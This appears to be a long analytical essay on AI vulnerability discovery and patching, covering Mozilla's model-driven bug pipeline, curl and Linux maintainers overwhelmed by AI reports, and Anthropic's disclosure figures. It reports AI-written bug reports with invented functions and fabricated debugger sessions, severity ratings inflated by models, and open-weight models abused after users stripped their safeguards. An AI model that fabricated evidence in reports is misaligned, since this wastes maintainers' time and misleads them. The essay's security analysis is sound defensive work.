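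Australia's cyber agency, the ASD, said it was "no longer safe" to assume that hostile actors would lag by many months, iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'* reported. The agency said researchers had reproduced many of Mythos's published discoveries with cheap open-weight models. Reproducing a discovery is easier than making it, however, because the researcher already knows there is something to find. Measuring how many unknown bugs an open-weight model can find in a program like Firefox would settle Stamos's forecast, but no public study seems to have done this. The Hacker News reports growing abuse of open-weight models whose users have removed the safeguards.

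### Faster browser releases

The best counterargument is that vendors can shorten the patch gap, as browser makers already have. By June, Mozilla was releasing small updates between major versions roughly weekly instead of monthly. On 1 September, with Firefox 155, it began releasing major versions every two weeks instead of every four.

Mozilla's *Firefox new release cadence and what to expect* (2026) gives mostly practical reasons for moving to a two-week release cycle. Firefox 152 had needed up to six unscheduled updates, and a regular schedule would deliver fixes sooner and be easier to plan around. Google made the same change to Chrome a week later and tied it directly to attacks that exploit published fixes. Mason and Ravichandran (2026) wrote in *Fresher features, faster fixes* that AI tools and outside reports were producing more patches, and that shorter cycles would keep the N-day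 gap "as small as possible".

A fix finished at a random point in the release cycle waits half a cycle on average for the next major release, so shortening the cycle from four weeks to two should cut the average wait from two weeks to one. The saving could be smaller because Mozilla was already shipping many fixes between major versions, and testing takes time on any schedule. The 19-day median comes from fixes that shipped before the change, and nobody seems to have repeated the measurement since.

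Faster releases also put more pressure on Mozilla's volunteers. Its support forum gets about 30% more questions in the ten days after a release. Forum volunteers had 18 quieter days before the next release on a four-week cycle, and now they have four. Mozilla warned them about burnout and said that translators would feel the pressure too. OMG! Ubuntu (2026) noted that the two-week cycle is still an experiment. Firefox's slower edition for organisations still gets regular security updates.

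Even a one-week wait is far longer than the hour Mythos Preview took to produce its first exploit. During that week, Firefox users depend on other protections, above all the sandbox. That is reasonable, and those protections, together with automatic updates, make Firefox a poor target for an attacker with easier options.

### Software that updates late or never

Most organisations are easier targets. Xiao and colleagues note that companies typically take many weeks or months to patch their software. They have some reason to be slow, because an update that breaks a payroll system or a production line can do as much damage as an attack.

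Even well-managed Windows computers are slow to install patches. Autopatch, Microsoft's service for automatically updating a company's machines, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of them and doesn't force a restart until day 11. Mythos Preview finished all eight of its Windows exploits well within that time.

The number of patches is also growing. In May, Anthropic reported that the latest release from the firewall maker Palo Alto Networks had over five times as many patches as usual, and that Microsoft expected its monthly batches to keep growing for some time. A company that tests every update before installing it has to test more updates, or test each one less thoroughly, while delay is becoming more dangerous.

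Factory controllers, medical devices and internet-connected household gadgets are even worse off. Many can be updated only during fixed maintenance periods or by the manufacturer, and some have to run without interruption. If the manufacturer has closed or stopped supporting the device, attackers can exploit a flaw for as long as the device is in use. For these devices, the attackers' advantage could last for decades, even if Holley is right about browsers.

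Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, accepts that "we all have systems we can't patch" but thinks the fear of AI can go too far. "Attackers aren't omnipotent," he said, according to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*. He advised organisations to expose fewer systems, deal with old ones and control more tightly who can log in to what. A hospital that can't repair the software in an old scanner can still keep the scanner off the internet and separate from the rest of the network.

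There is some evidence that such measures would help against AI. Even on the AI Security Institute's undefended test network, Mythos Preview completed the attack in only three of ten attempts. According to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*, the Institute concluded that the model could take over small, poorly defended systems once someone had given it access. The Institute recommended regular updates, but also strict access controls and thorough logging, neither of which depends on a patch arriving in time.

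## The maintainers' case that fixing is the limit

Before a hospital can install a patch, somebody has to write it. Open-source maintainers, who look after a project's code and decide what goes into it, say the work now gets stuck at this step because people using AI find bugs faster than maintainers can check and fix them. On this view, Firefox is a poor guide to open source in general because Mozilla has paid staff to do that work.

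### The staff behind Firefox's fixes

More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, and others built the pipeline, sorted the bugs, tested the fixes and managed their release. Even so, Mozilla wrote that keeping up meant long days for months. If 100 people had written all 423 of April's security fixes, they would have averaged about four each. The people running the model also worked closely with the engineers who received its bugs, so they could change the pipeline when its reports caused problems.

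Few projects have anything like this. curl, a tool for transferring data over the internet, is in most phones, cars and televisions. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that there are about thirty billion copies. No company or foundation owns it. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* that five of its maintainers came to its annual meeting in May. Support contracts pay for some of them to work on curl full time, so it is better off than many projects. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg says that too many projects depend on a single maintainer.

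### What one report requires

Suppose a stranger sends the invented list bug to a project with two part-time maintainers. One of them builds the right version of the program and runs the test case to see whether it fails. The same maintainer then has to search for earlier reports of the bug, which may describe it differently, and decide whether an attacker could use it and how serious it is.

The repair might be a single line, but somebody has to write it, somebody else should review it, and both need to test that lists still work on every system the project supports. If people still use older versions, the maintainers also have to port the fix to those, where the surrounding code may be different. Then they make a release and publish a notice saying which versions are affected.

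Porting fixes is easy to neglect. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses research into fixes that had reached a project's main code but not a version people run. Such gaps, once very hard to find, are now easy to find, presumably for attackers as well.

Stenberg (2026) estimated in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, the slides for an October talk, that each report takes hours to days of work. He added that better reports take longer and that the fix is usually quick once the maintainers have confirmed the bug. A developer of Firefox's JavaScript engine, SpiderMonkey, posting as sfink, said much the same in the Hacker News thread that HieronymusBosch started. The developer agreed that finding bugs was probably no longer the bottleneck and said that validating them was.

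"Fixing" is a slightly imprecise name for the limit, because much of the scarce labor is judging reports, and only the few people who know the code well can do it. This affects which remedies are likely to help.

### From false reports to true ones

Until early 2026, maintainers mostly complained that AI reports were false. In his slides, Stenberg analyzes one that named a nonexistent function, included an invented debugger session and described a crash that never happened. A model can write such a report in seconds, but a maintainer has to look for the function and try to reproduce the crash before rejecting it.

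The slides also quote Contrast Security's estimate of the cost of reviewing AI findings. An AI scan of a business program with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would take 1,780 hours and cost $128,000, about 400 times the price of the scan, not including any fixes. Contrast sells security tools, so it has an interest in making raw AI scans look expensive, but half an hour per finding is not a high estimate by curl's standards.

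The reporter does none of that work and may get public credit or a CVE. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) describes this imbalance, citing curl, which stopped paying for bug reports after AI-written ones multiplied. Autonomous agents made the problem worse. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week, and said that some were now getting hundreds at once. According to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), he added that many of the senders couldn't answer basic follow-up questions.

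Then the reports improved. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer of the Linux kernel, said in March, "Something happened a month ago, and the world switched." He couldn't explain the change, but in The Register's *Linux kernel czar says AI bug reports aren't slop anymore* (2026), he said open-source projects in general were now getting real reports made with AI. He had found the earlier "slop" more funny than worrying, but the kernel has far more maintainers than curl to share the work.

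In April, Willison (2026) quoted figures from Willy Tarreau, who also works on the kernel. About two years earlier, the kernel's security mailing list had received two or three reports a week. That rose to perhaps ten a week over the following year, an increase Tarreau attributed entirely to slop. Since January the list had received five to ten a *day*, most of them correct, and the security team had to bring in more maintainers.

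Stenberg dates the change at curl to about March, and by autumn he described false reports as "practically gone". He considers the new problem much harder. A maintainer can close a false report after refuting it, but a true one requires all the work described above.

Zorz (2026), however, in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, reported in October on a Linux Foundation survey in which AI slop hit large projects hardest and their maintainers ranked burnout as their top concern. This may be compatible with Stenberg's account, because he was writing only about vulnerability reports, and people also use "slop" for bad code contributions. But the survey is a reason not to treat curl's experience as typical.

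### What the flood was like

In May, curl was getting more than one vulnerability report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. Stenberg was spending almost all his time on the reports. His wife had raised concerns about his working hours for the first time, and he worried about the rest of the team. Twelve confirmed vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release, a record for the project. About two weeks later there were eighteen, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*.

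The maintainers then refused all vulnerability reports throughout July. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* that they felt relief within days and went back to reviewing contributions they had neglected. He called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He didn't yet know whether attackers had benefited but said he would be surprised if they had.

Stenberg also admits that curl can't ignore the reports forever. Most of the flaws are minor, and many involve combinations of options that nobody is likely to use. But in October curl released a version early to fix a vulnerability it rated high severity, the first with that rating since 2023, along with 21 less serious ones. Stenberg says AI played some part in every vulnerability report of recent months, so it presumably helped find that one too.

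The kernel's developers complained more about duplicates. Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds, wrote in his announcement of a test version of Linux 7.1 that AI reports had made the security list "almost entirely unmanageable". *Kernel prepatch 7.1-rc4* quotes him as saying that people spent all their time forwarding reports or explaining that somebody had already fixed the bug. New kernel documentation, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, says that several researchers often find the same bug on the same day. Each new person with a good model can therefore add work for the maintainers without finding any new bugs.

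Still, *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026) reports that Kroah-Hartman showed a slide in September on which the number of CVEs fixed per release rose from around 500 to nearly 2,000. The kernel team assigns CVEs to a very wide range of bug fixes, so few of these are likely to be serious. Even so, the increase suggests that a project with many paid developers can fix far more than it used to, as Mozilla did. The maintainers' argument applies best to projects without such developers.

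### Maintainers who wanted the reports

Few of these maintainers want people to stop looking for bugs. During the flood of reports in May, Stenberg wrote that every reported problem leads to a fix. Before he saw anything from Mythos, other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over eight to ten months. He calls such tools significantly better than any earlier code analyser, and warns that projects without them give attackers time to find the flaws first.

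Stenberg was much less impressed by Mythos itself. Somebody with access ran it on curl for him in May, and its report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours' work, curl's security team accepted one, which it rated low severity. Three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already describes, and the last was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty other bugs, with almost no false alarms. Stenberg concluded that the hype around the model had been "primarily marketing". He acknowledged that the earlier tools had already found the easier bugs, and that results from one project prove little about how Mythos performs on others.

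curl nevertheless signed up in October for OSS-Scanner, a service in which Anthropic scans important open-source projects. Early in November it sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg filed them over several days to spare his colleagues. They confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all low in severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three more were not bugs at all. The last one had the issue backwards, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Stenberg wrote that if the findings stayed this trivial, the project might reconsider taking part.

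### How many of Glasswing's finds maintainers have fixed

Anthropic's figures are the best evidence beyond curl and the kernel. The company published the first set on 22 May, when its models had produced 23,019 *candidates* in open-source code. A candidate is a crash or suspected flaw before anyone has checked it. Reviewers, mostly at six outside security firms, had examined 1,752 candidates that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 valid and agreed that 1,094 were high or critical.

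Anthropic had also disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 projects. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) points out that "disclosed" here means reported privately to the maintainers. The total is close to the number of valid findings, 1,587, only by coincidence. Anthropic had sent 1,129 of the disclosed bugs without review, at the maintainers' request. Only the other 467 had passed review, so most of the valid findings had not reached anyone who could fix them.

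Maintainers had patched 97 of the 1,596 candidate bugs Anthropic had told them about, or 6%. The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* (2026) compared the 97 patches with all 23,019 candidates, which makes the maintainers look far slower than they were, since Anthropic had told them about only 7% of those.

The Cloud Security Alliance made a different mistake in June when it wrote that maintainers were receiving mainly real and severe vulnerabilities. Anthropic estimated that only 530 of the 1,596 vulnerabilities were of high or critical severity. Maintainers had patched 75 of those, or 14%, compared with 22 of the remaining 1,066, or 2%. They seem to have prioritized the most severe bugs.

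Even the 6% partly reflected timing. Many reports were only weeks old, and Anthropic was still early in the 90 days it normally allows before publishing details. It also said it was probably missing some fixes that maintainers had made without announcing them. It put the average time to patch a serious bug at two weeks, but that early figure presumably leaves out the bugs that maintainers had not yet fixed, which would take longer.

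Anthropic's third explanation was that maintainers were overloaded and Anthropic was adding to the load. Some had asked it to slow down so they had time to design patches. Slowing down would help them, but it wouldn't keep the bugs secret, because several researchers often find the same one.

By 2 November, the date of the latest figures from Anthropic (2026), most of the reports counted in May were more than five months old.

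| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed | 1,752 (rated high or critical only) | 6,376 (all ratings) |
| Judged valid | 1,587 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects | 281 | 680 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported bugs that had been patched doubled to 12%. But between the two dates the number of reports grew by about 21 a day and the number of patches by about three, so the number of reported bugs without a known patch rose from roughly 1,500 to 4,500. Maintainers had answered 71% of the reports, down from 91% in May.

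Timing can no longer explain most of the gap between reported and patched bugs. Even if all 629 patches had been for bugs reported by 22 May, they would cover only 39% of the bugs reported by then. Some of the rest may be duplicates, bugs whose fixes Anthropic missed, or bugs that the maintainers don't intend to fix, but these are unlikely to account for all of them.

The other backlog is at Anthropic. Its reviewers had judged 6,009 findings valid, but maintainers had received only 1,862 reports that came through that review, plus 3,225 that Anthropic sent directly. Some of the valid findings were duplicates, but Anthropic says many confirmed bugs are waiting because it and the six firms it pays for help lack the capacity to report them. So even a well-funded company has run short of people to check and report bugs.

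### VulnCheck's doubts about the findings

The sharpest outside criticism of these figures comes from Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on which vulnerabilities attackers exploit. VulnCheck benefits if customers think long lists of AI findings need expert sorting. But Garrity worked from Anthropic's public ledger, which lists each finding Anthropic has reported or plans to report, so others can check the analysis.

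In June, Garrity (2026) estimated in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to send out all its candidates at its early pace. The same calculation with November's figures gives more than four years for those still unsent, because the list has grown but the pace has not increased. Many candidates would fail review, so neither estimate is a forecast. Garrity worried that others, including attackers, would find many of the bugs in the meantime.

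About five months after Glasswing's launch, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 202 fixed entries in the ledger and 245 that Anthropic had withdrawn. Garrity therefore doubted the company's claim that over 91% of reviewed findings were real. The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when the finding duplicates a known issue or when an edit to the details creates a new entry (*About this dashboard*, 2026). Withdrawing a finding is also much quicker than fixing one, so withdrawals would build up first even if nearly all the findings were real.

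The OSS-Scanner results at curl suggest a better explanation of the disagreement. Of the 45 findings, 41 (91%) pointed to a real problem, which is close to Anthropic's rate, but curl accepted only five (11%) as vulnerabilities. Anthropic's rate includes real bugs that the maintainers may decline to fix, for example because the project never promised to defend against that kind of attack. So almost everything Anthropic sends can be real even when a maintainer rightly thinks that most of it has little to do with security. curl is an extreme case, because its code is unusually well tested and its team had just raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability.

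Garrity's point about severity is harder to answer. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. In the May figures, the outside firms also rated findings lower than Claude did, confirming its high or critical rating for only 62% of those they reviewed, so maintainers playing down flaws in their own code probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Both results show much less agreement than the 89% exact agreement that Carlini and colleagues had reported in April. Severity ratings are supposed to help busy maintainers decide what to fix first, and they can't do that if nine findings in ten are rated urgent.

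The ledger also listed 18 bugs that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. That is a small number, but each report added to a maintainer's reading without leading to a fix.

### Test cases and patches

Torvalds asked people who find bugs with AI to "create a patch too" and add some value to the AI's work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*. Kroah-Hartman already does this with an AI bug-finding system he calls Clanker T1000. He also approved Tarreau's addition to the kernel's documentation, which warns that maintainers may ignore unverified AI reports. In the message Kroah-Hartman answered, Tarreau wrote that reports usually meet the standard when the sender has verified both the bug and the proposed fix.

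A test case lets a maintainer confirm a bug in minutes. Stenberg says that producing one used to be a hard part of a researcher's job but now takes "just a prompt or two".

AI-written patches help less. sfink doesn't get "a huge amount of value" from the ones attached to Firefox bugs. They can illustrate the problem or serve as a starting point, but the model's analysis is usually wrong in some subtle and important way. sfink still has to work out the right fix independently, even in the handful of cases where it matches the model's. Stenberg found a few of the OSS-Scanner patches almost exactly right, but more often somebody had to study the report and write the fix. Bressers (2026) interviewed a co-author of a study of AI-written security patches and summarized the result in the episode's title, *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*.

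Model-written patches also save time on writing the fix, which Stenberg says is usually the quick part. Maintainers asked for patches partly because writing one forced the reporter to understand the bug. A model-written patch doesn't show that the reporter understands it, and the maintainer also has to review the patch.

Companies have had better results with their own code. Anthropic said in May that customers of its Claude Security product had used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. It explained that open source differs because fixes there usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure. Anthropic sells the product and didn't say how serious the bugs were. Still, the figure suggests that AI-written patches can speed up the work when paid staff who know the code check them.

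### Using AI to sort the reports

Another possibility is to filter findings before maintainers see them. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. That is an average of about 16 per project, which a small team could plausibly get through. Filtering moves the work of checking from the maintainers to the people who ran the scan. It should also remove duplicates within a single scan, though it can't catch those between researchers who don't know about each other.

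Models are weakest at the judgement that maintainers most need help with. Stenberg says they are still bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability, as are human reporters. Grant Bourzikas, Cloudflare's chief security officer, told CyberScoop that AI scanners had made sorting bugs harder. The scanners tend to give users what they ask for, so they produce speculative reports that a person has to follow up. Mozilla avoided much of this because its pipeline used AddressSanitizer, which could clearly detect memory errors. No tool can determine as clearly whether curl's documentation already warns about some odd behaviour.

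### Paying maintainers

If too few people know the code, the obvious remedy is to pay for more of them. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source groups, of which $2.5 million went to Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation and the rest to the Apache Software Foundation. The $4 million would come to less than $6,000 per project if it were split evenly among the 680 projects that had received Anthropic's reports by November. Anthropic also partnered with Alpha-Omega to help maintainers process reports. The Cloud Security Alliance wants the large companies and governments that rely on open-source software to fund maintainers as they would fund other infrastructure.

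Extra money would take time to help, because a new developer has to learn the code before being much use at judging reports. Stenberg said in May that it was already a little late for short-term help, but he still wanted more of the companies that depend on curl to buy support contracts so that the project could hire. They had a reason to in July, when curl promised to keep helping paying customers while refusing everyone else's vulnerability reports for the month, but no new company signed up.

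## How much came from the model and how much from Mozilla's tooling

In May, Mozilla credited both Mythos Preview and its own software around the model for the 271 bugs, but did not say how much each contributed. Other projects can copy Mozilla's method even if they can't hire more developers. They can expect similar results from models they already have if most of the bugs came from the software, but they need access to Mythos Preview or something as good if most came from the model itself.

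### The pipeline, step by step

After fixing the bugs Anthropic sent in February, Mozilla built its own harness on top of the systems it already used for fuzzing. The engineers watched the first runs live in a terminal and adjusted the instructions until the results were good, then scaled up. As Mozilla described it, the finished pipeline works roughly like this:

1. Engineers choose a target, usually one file or function, using their own judgement and automated signals.
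2. The harness tells the model that this code contains a bug and instructs it to find the bug and build a test case.
3. The model reads the code, guesses what might go wrong, writes a test case and runs it in a copy of Firefox. If nothing breaks, it changes the guess or the test and tries again.
4. The harness keeps a finding only if the test case makes Firefox fail reproducibly.
5. Many of these jobs run at once, each on a temporary virtual machine with its own target file.
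6. The pipeline discards findings that duplicate known bugs.
7. Staff rate the remaining bugs and pass them to engineers, who write, review and ship the fixes.

In step 2, the harness prompts the model with the claim that a bug exists, which is usually untrue. In Anthropic's February search, fewer than one file in 50 yielded a bug of any kind. The claim presumably keeps the model from ending its search early. It also encourages the model to report bugs that don't exist, and step 4 catches those false reports.

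Mozilla thinks other projects could reuse a harness like this, but that each has to build the rest of the pipeline around its own code, tools and staff. Mozilla already had a fuzzing operation to build on, which few projects have. It also had the staff to respond when Anthropic's reports arrived. In Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026), Grinstead describes mobilising "as sort of an incident response", with several engineering teams checking findings and writing patches.

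### Why running tests removed the false alarms

In Mozilla's early trials of language models, GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 read high-risk code and reported possible vulnerabilities, but they couldn't run anything. The trials showed some promise, but too many of the reports were wrong for Mozilla to use the method at scale.

A model that only reads code can't test its guesses. It might report that a script can delete a list item while Firefox is drawing the list, because it missed a check in another file that prevents this. Someone at Mozilla then has to find that check.

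Because serious bugs are rare, even a modest error rate can make most reports false. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, 100 of which contain a serious bug. If a model flags all 100 but also flags 10% of the sound functions, it produces 100 true reports and 990 false ones, so about one report in eleven is right. At half an hour per report, the figure Contrast Security used, engineers would spend about 500 hours on the false ones.

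Now suppose the model has to supply a test case that triggers an AddressSanitizer error. Nearly all of the 990 false reports disappear, because no test can trigger a bug that isn't there. The wrong guesses still use computer time, but they no longer take up engineers' time. However, real bugs also disappear if the model can't write a working test for them. If it can do so for only 40 of the 100 real bugs, the search misses 60. A better model writes better tests and misses fewer bugs, so the harness and the model each make the other more useful.

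Anthropic's own search in February relied on similar checks, which Ben Asher and colleagues call "task verifiers" and also recommend for fixing bugs. An automatic test can confirm that a patch has removed the bug, and the project's existing tests can show whether the patch broke anything else.

In HieronymusBosch's Hacker News thread, the Mozilla engineer mccr8 warned that the method is "only as good as your validator". AddressSanitizer is a very good validator for memory errors in C and C++, and any project written in those languages can use it. For subtler bugs, mccr8 suggested adding a function to Firefox that crashes only in the privileged parent process. Triggering that crash would prove that the model could run its own code there. A project written mostly in a memory-safe language would need to devise checks of this kind before it could copy much of what Mozilla did.

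### A table with too many rows

The table bug shows what the model contributes. Firefox stores the row count in a 16-bit field, where 65,536 wraps around to 0, so it limits the number a page can set to 65,535. A page can get past that limit with rowspan=0, which doesn't specify a number of rows.

Someone reading the code can notice that gap, but a fuzzer would need extraordinary luck to find it. If a fuzzer builds a table row by row, with a 99% chance of adding another row each time, its tables will average about 100 rows, and the chance that one passes 65,535 rows is 0.99^65,535, or about 1 in 10^286. The fuzzer's developers could make it build enormous tables, but they would first need a reason to suspect that the number of rows mattered. Fuzzers that learn from feedback would probably not do much better, because they usually favour inputs that reach new code, and the 60,000th row runs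 much the same code as the 100th.

In mccr8's example, from a talk by somebody at Anthropic, the faulty code runs only if the input passes a checksum, a number computed from the data to detect errors. Random data passes a 32-bit checksum about once in four billion tries. A model can read the faulty code, work out the correct checksum and put it in the test case. IainIreland said that fuzzing can explore far more states but AI is better at picking good ones.

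Developers can still use what the models find to improve older tools. sfink, the SpiderMonkey developer, maintains a program that checks Firefox's source code for one particular kind of memory bug. The program skipped one case that sfink had thought unlikely to cause real bugs. When a Claude model started reporting vulnerabilities of that type, sfink extended the program to cover it. By the time the program had scanned all of Firefox, Claude had already found every important problem on the program's list. The program also listed several others, and sfink doesn't know whether anything can trigger them. Unlike Claude, the program can check every new change quickly and give the same answer each time.

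### Why 22 against 271 does not compare the models

Holley's April post gave the counts of bugs found by Opus 4.6 (22) and Mythos (271) together, in a passage that Schneier quoted. Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) presented the counts as a comparison of the two models, but almost everything else about the two searches was different too.

| | Opus 4.6, Firefox 148 | Mythos Preview, Firefox 150 |
|---|---|---|
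| Who ran the search | Anthropic, from outside | Mozilla's own staff |
| Length of search | Two weeks | Not published |
| Code searched | Nearly 6,000 C++ files | Not published |
| Tooling | Anthropic's | Mozilla's full pipeline |
| Vulnerabilities | 22 | 271 |

On Lobsters, another discussion site for programmers, one reader said Mozilla's May post seemed to imply that Mythos had found its bugs in code Opus had already scanned in the same way, and asked whether the harness had changed along with the model. Others wanted Mozilla to publish its prompts.

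A better baseline would be the number of bugs that Opus found using Mozilla's own harness. Mozilla never gave that number, but its monthly totals, which Willison (2026) copied from the chart, allow a rough upper estimate. Mozilla fixed 137 security bugs in February and March. Two months at January's rate would have produced 50, and Anthropic's search accounts for another 22. That leaves 65 that Mozilla could have found with Opus. In April, about 37 more came from the pipeline running models other than Mythos. The total is about 100, compared with about 308 for Mythos.

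The true figure for the other models is probably below 100, because reports from outside Mozilla were rising too. On this estimate, Mythos found at least three times as many bugs as the other models in the same pipeline. That is a large difference, but much smaller than the twelvefold difference between 22 and 271.

Even this comparison is imperfect, because Mozilla used Opus first and began with small experiments aimed at sandbox escapes. The estimate is more useful for showing what a publicly available model could do. If Opus and the other models found only 50 bugs, half the upper estimate, that would still be more than Mozilla fixed from all sources in two average months of 2025.

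### Small models and Anthropic's showcase bugs

AISLE, the company Schneier cited when he doubted that finding the bugs required Mythos, sells an AI system that finds and fixes bugs. Its founder, Fort, tested whether small, cheap models could recognise the bugs Anthropic had chosen to showcase. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes a test in which he gave eight models a single faulty function from FreeBSD, an operating system. He explained what the function does and which value an attacker could control, then asked in one message for vulnerabilities, without letting the models run anything. All eight found the bug, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write).

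Results varied widely on a subtler bug in OpenBSD, another operating system. One model explained the whole flaw, another explained part of it well, and a third, which had done very well on the FreeBSD bug, called the code robust. Fort concluded that no model was best at everything and that a company's lasting advantage comes from "the system, not the model".

The test's main weakness is that Fort gave the models the relevant code. In a discussion titled *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, a commenter compared this to looking for a needle among two pieces of straw instead of in a haystack. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the models also received hints about what to look for. Fort had disclosed most of this, and he described the tests as narrow probes that did not show small models could find and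 exploit these bugs on their own.

A reader then gave one of the models the *repaired* FreeBSD function, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort tested six models three times each on the repaired code, and 12 of the 18 answers were false alarms. Only one model was right every time. In the invented program with 10,000 functions, a model that raised false alarms at that rate would flag 6,600 safe functions, and only one report in 67 would be right. The rate on ordinary code is probably lower, because a repaired function looks much more like a vulnerable one than most code does. Fort saw the result as further evidence that the surrounding system matters, since it has to catch these errors.

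AISLE's defenders have a reasonable reply to the haystack objection. Hacker News user apexalpha pointed out that a harness can split a program into files and tell the model that each one contains a bug, so the model never has to search the whole program at once. Mozilla's harness does almost exactly this.

But Fort chose his function because he knew it contained a bug, whereas Mozilla had to search many files without knowing which ones did. Mozilla's models also had to write a working test and follow bugs beyond the target file. For example, the 15-year-old bug in the caption element for form fields depends on features in distant parts of the browser. Fort's experiment shows that small models can do some of the reading in step 3, but it didn't test the rest of the search.

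AISLE's record on live software is better evidence that tooling matters. Fort writes that since mid-2025 AISLE's system, which uses several companies' models, has been credited with more than 180 CVEs in over 30 projects, including 15 in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. AISLE later counted three FreeBSD CVEs for itself and three for Anthropic in the same release cycle. Those are too few to rank the two companies, and AISLE has a product to sell. Still, the longer record shows that specialists with good tooling were finding serious bugs in well-tested code before Mythos was announced, though not that an ordinary project could do the same.

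The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports another replication, in which the company Vidoc Security ran GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 in OpenCode, an open coding agent. This setup is closer to Mozilla's than sending a model single messages, but Vidoc also knew which bugs it was trying to reproduce.

flyingpenguin's *Seventy-Five Cents Gets You an Anthropic Mythos Killer* describes how Ottenheimer tried it with even cheaper models, using code from Anthropic's launch post rather than from Firefox. Claude Haiku 4.5 made a first pass, and Sonnet 4.6 examined the likely places more closely. In two minutes, for 74.5 cents, they produced eight findings. Two matched bugs that Anthropic had showcased, and the other six were unverified.

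He acknowledged that some of the six might be false alarms. Checking them at half an hour each would take three hours of skilled work, which costs far more than 75 cents. His result shows that finding possible bugs has become very cheap, but Mozilla's trials with GPT-4 and Sonnet 3.5 had already shown that possible bugs alone weren't much use.

### The threshold argument

The best evidence that the model mattered is the timing of the good reports. A Hacker News user asked IainIreland whether Mythos was doing anything that Opus couldn't have done with the right prompts. IainIreland, who had never used Mythos and could judge only by the bugs that reached him, replied that perhaps Opus could find bugs like these, "but if so, where are they?" All the AI-related security bugs he had recently fixed seemed to come from Mythos.

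People had a good reason to report such bugs before Mythos, because Mozilla pays thousands of dollars for a security bug, and a test case that crashes Firefox in an interesting way is often enough to earn the money. sfink said some people had been filing good reports, but only a trickle compared with what came afterwards.

The timing is suggestive but inconclusive. Outsiders didn't have Mozilla's pipeline, and people who wanted to use the bugs in attacks would have kept quiet. IainIreland also works on only one part of Firefox. In Mozilla's chart, the number of fixes had already roughly tripled by March, before most of the Mythos fixes shipped.

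His explanation for the difference is more persuasive than the timing. He had asked Opus to look for problems similar to one he was fixing. It flagged a possible one, but when he asked for a test case, it worked for 20 minutes and stopped without producing one. He suspected that Mythos would have found a little sooner why the idea failed and spent the remaining effort on a better one. He thought Opus had trouble "chaining all the pieces together consistently" rather than lacking any particular ability. He compared the models to 3.6 and 3.8 kilograms of uranium-232, which are nearly the same amount, though only the larger reaches critical mass.

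For example, suppose a model has to get eight steps right in a row to find a bug and prove it.

| Chance of getting each step right | Success in one attempt | At least one success in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6% | 45% |
| 80% | 17% | 84% |
| 90% | 43% | over 99% |

A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes all the steps in one attempt about seven times as often as a model that does so 70% of the time, though the two would look fairly similar to someone watching a single step.

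The last column shows how tooling can make up for a weaker model. Ten attempts by the weakest model in the table find the bug about as often as one attempt by the strongest. By Ottenheimer's figures, Mythos Preview cost five times as much per attempt as Opus 4.6. At that ratio, the ten attempts would cost only twice as much as the single one. Fort similarly argues that a thousand adequate detectives searching everywhere will beat a brilliant one who has to guess where to look.

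Running a weaker model many times works only if the attempts are independent. If the model misreads the same function in the same way every time, the tenth attempt is no better than the first. The method also requires a validator, because without one the extra attempts mostly produce false alarms. Running Opus repeatedly on files where Mythos found bugs would show how much repetition helps, but Mozilla has published no such test.

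### Newer models

OpenAI has since compared two models in the same harness, though on writing exploits rather than finding bugs. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber exploited 948 Linux vulnerabilities, nearly six times as many as the 166 exploited by the older GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence that models matter, but the vulnerabilities were already known, and OpenAI had tuned GPT-6 Cyber for security work.

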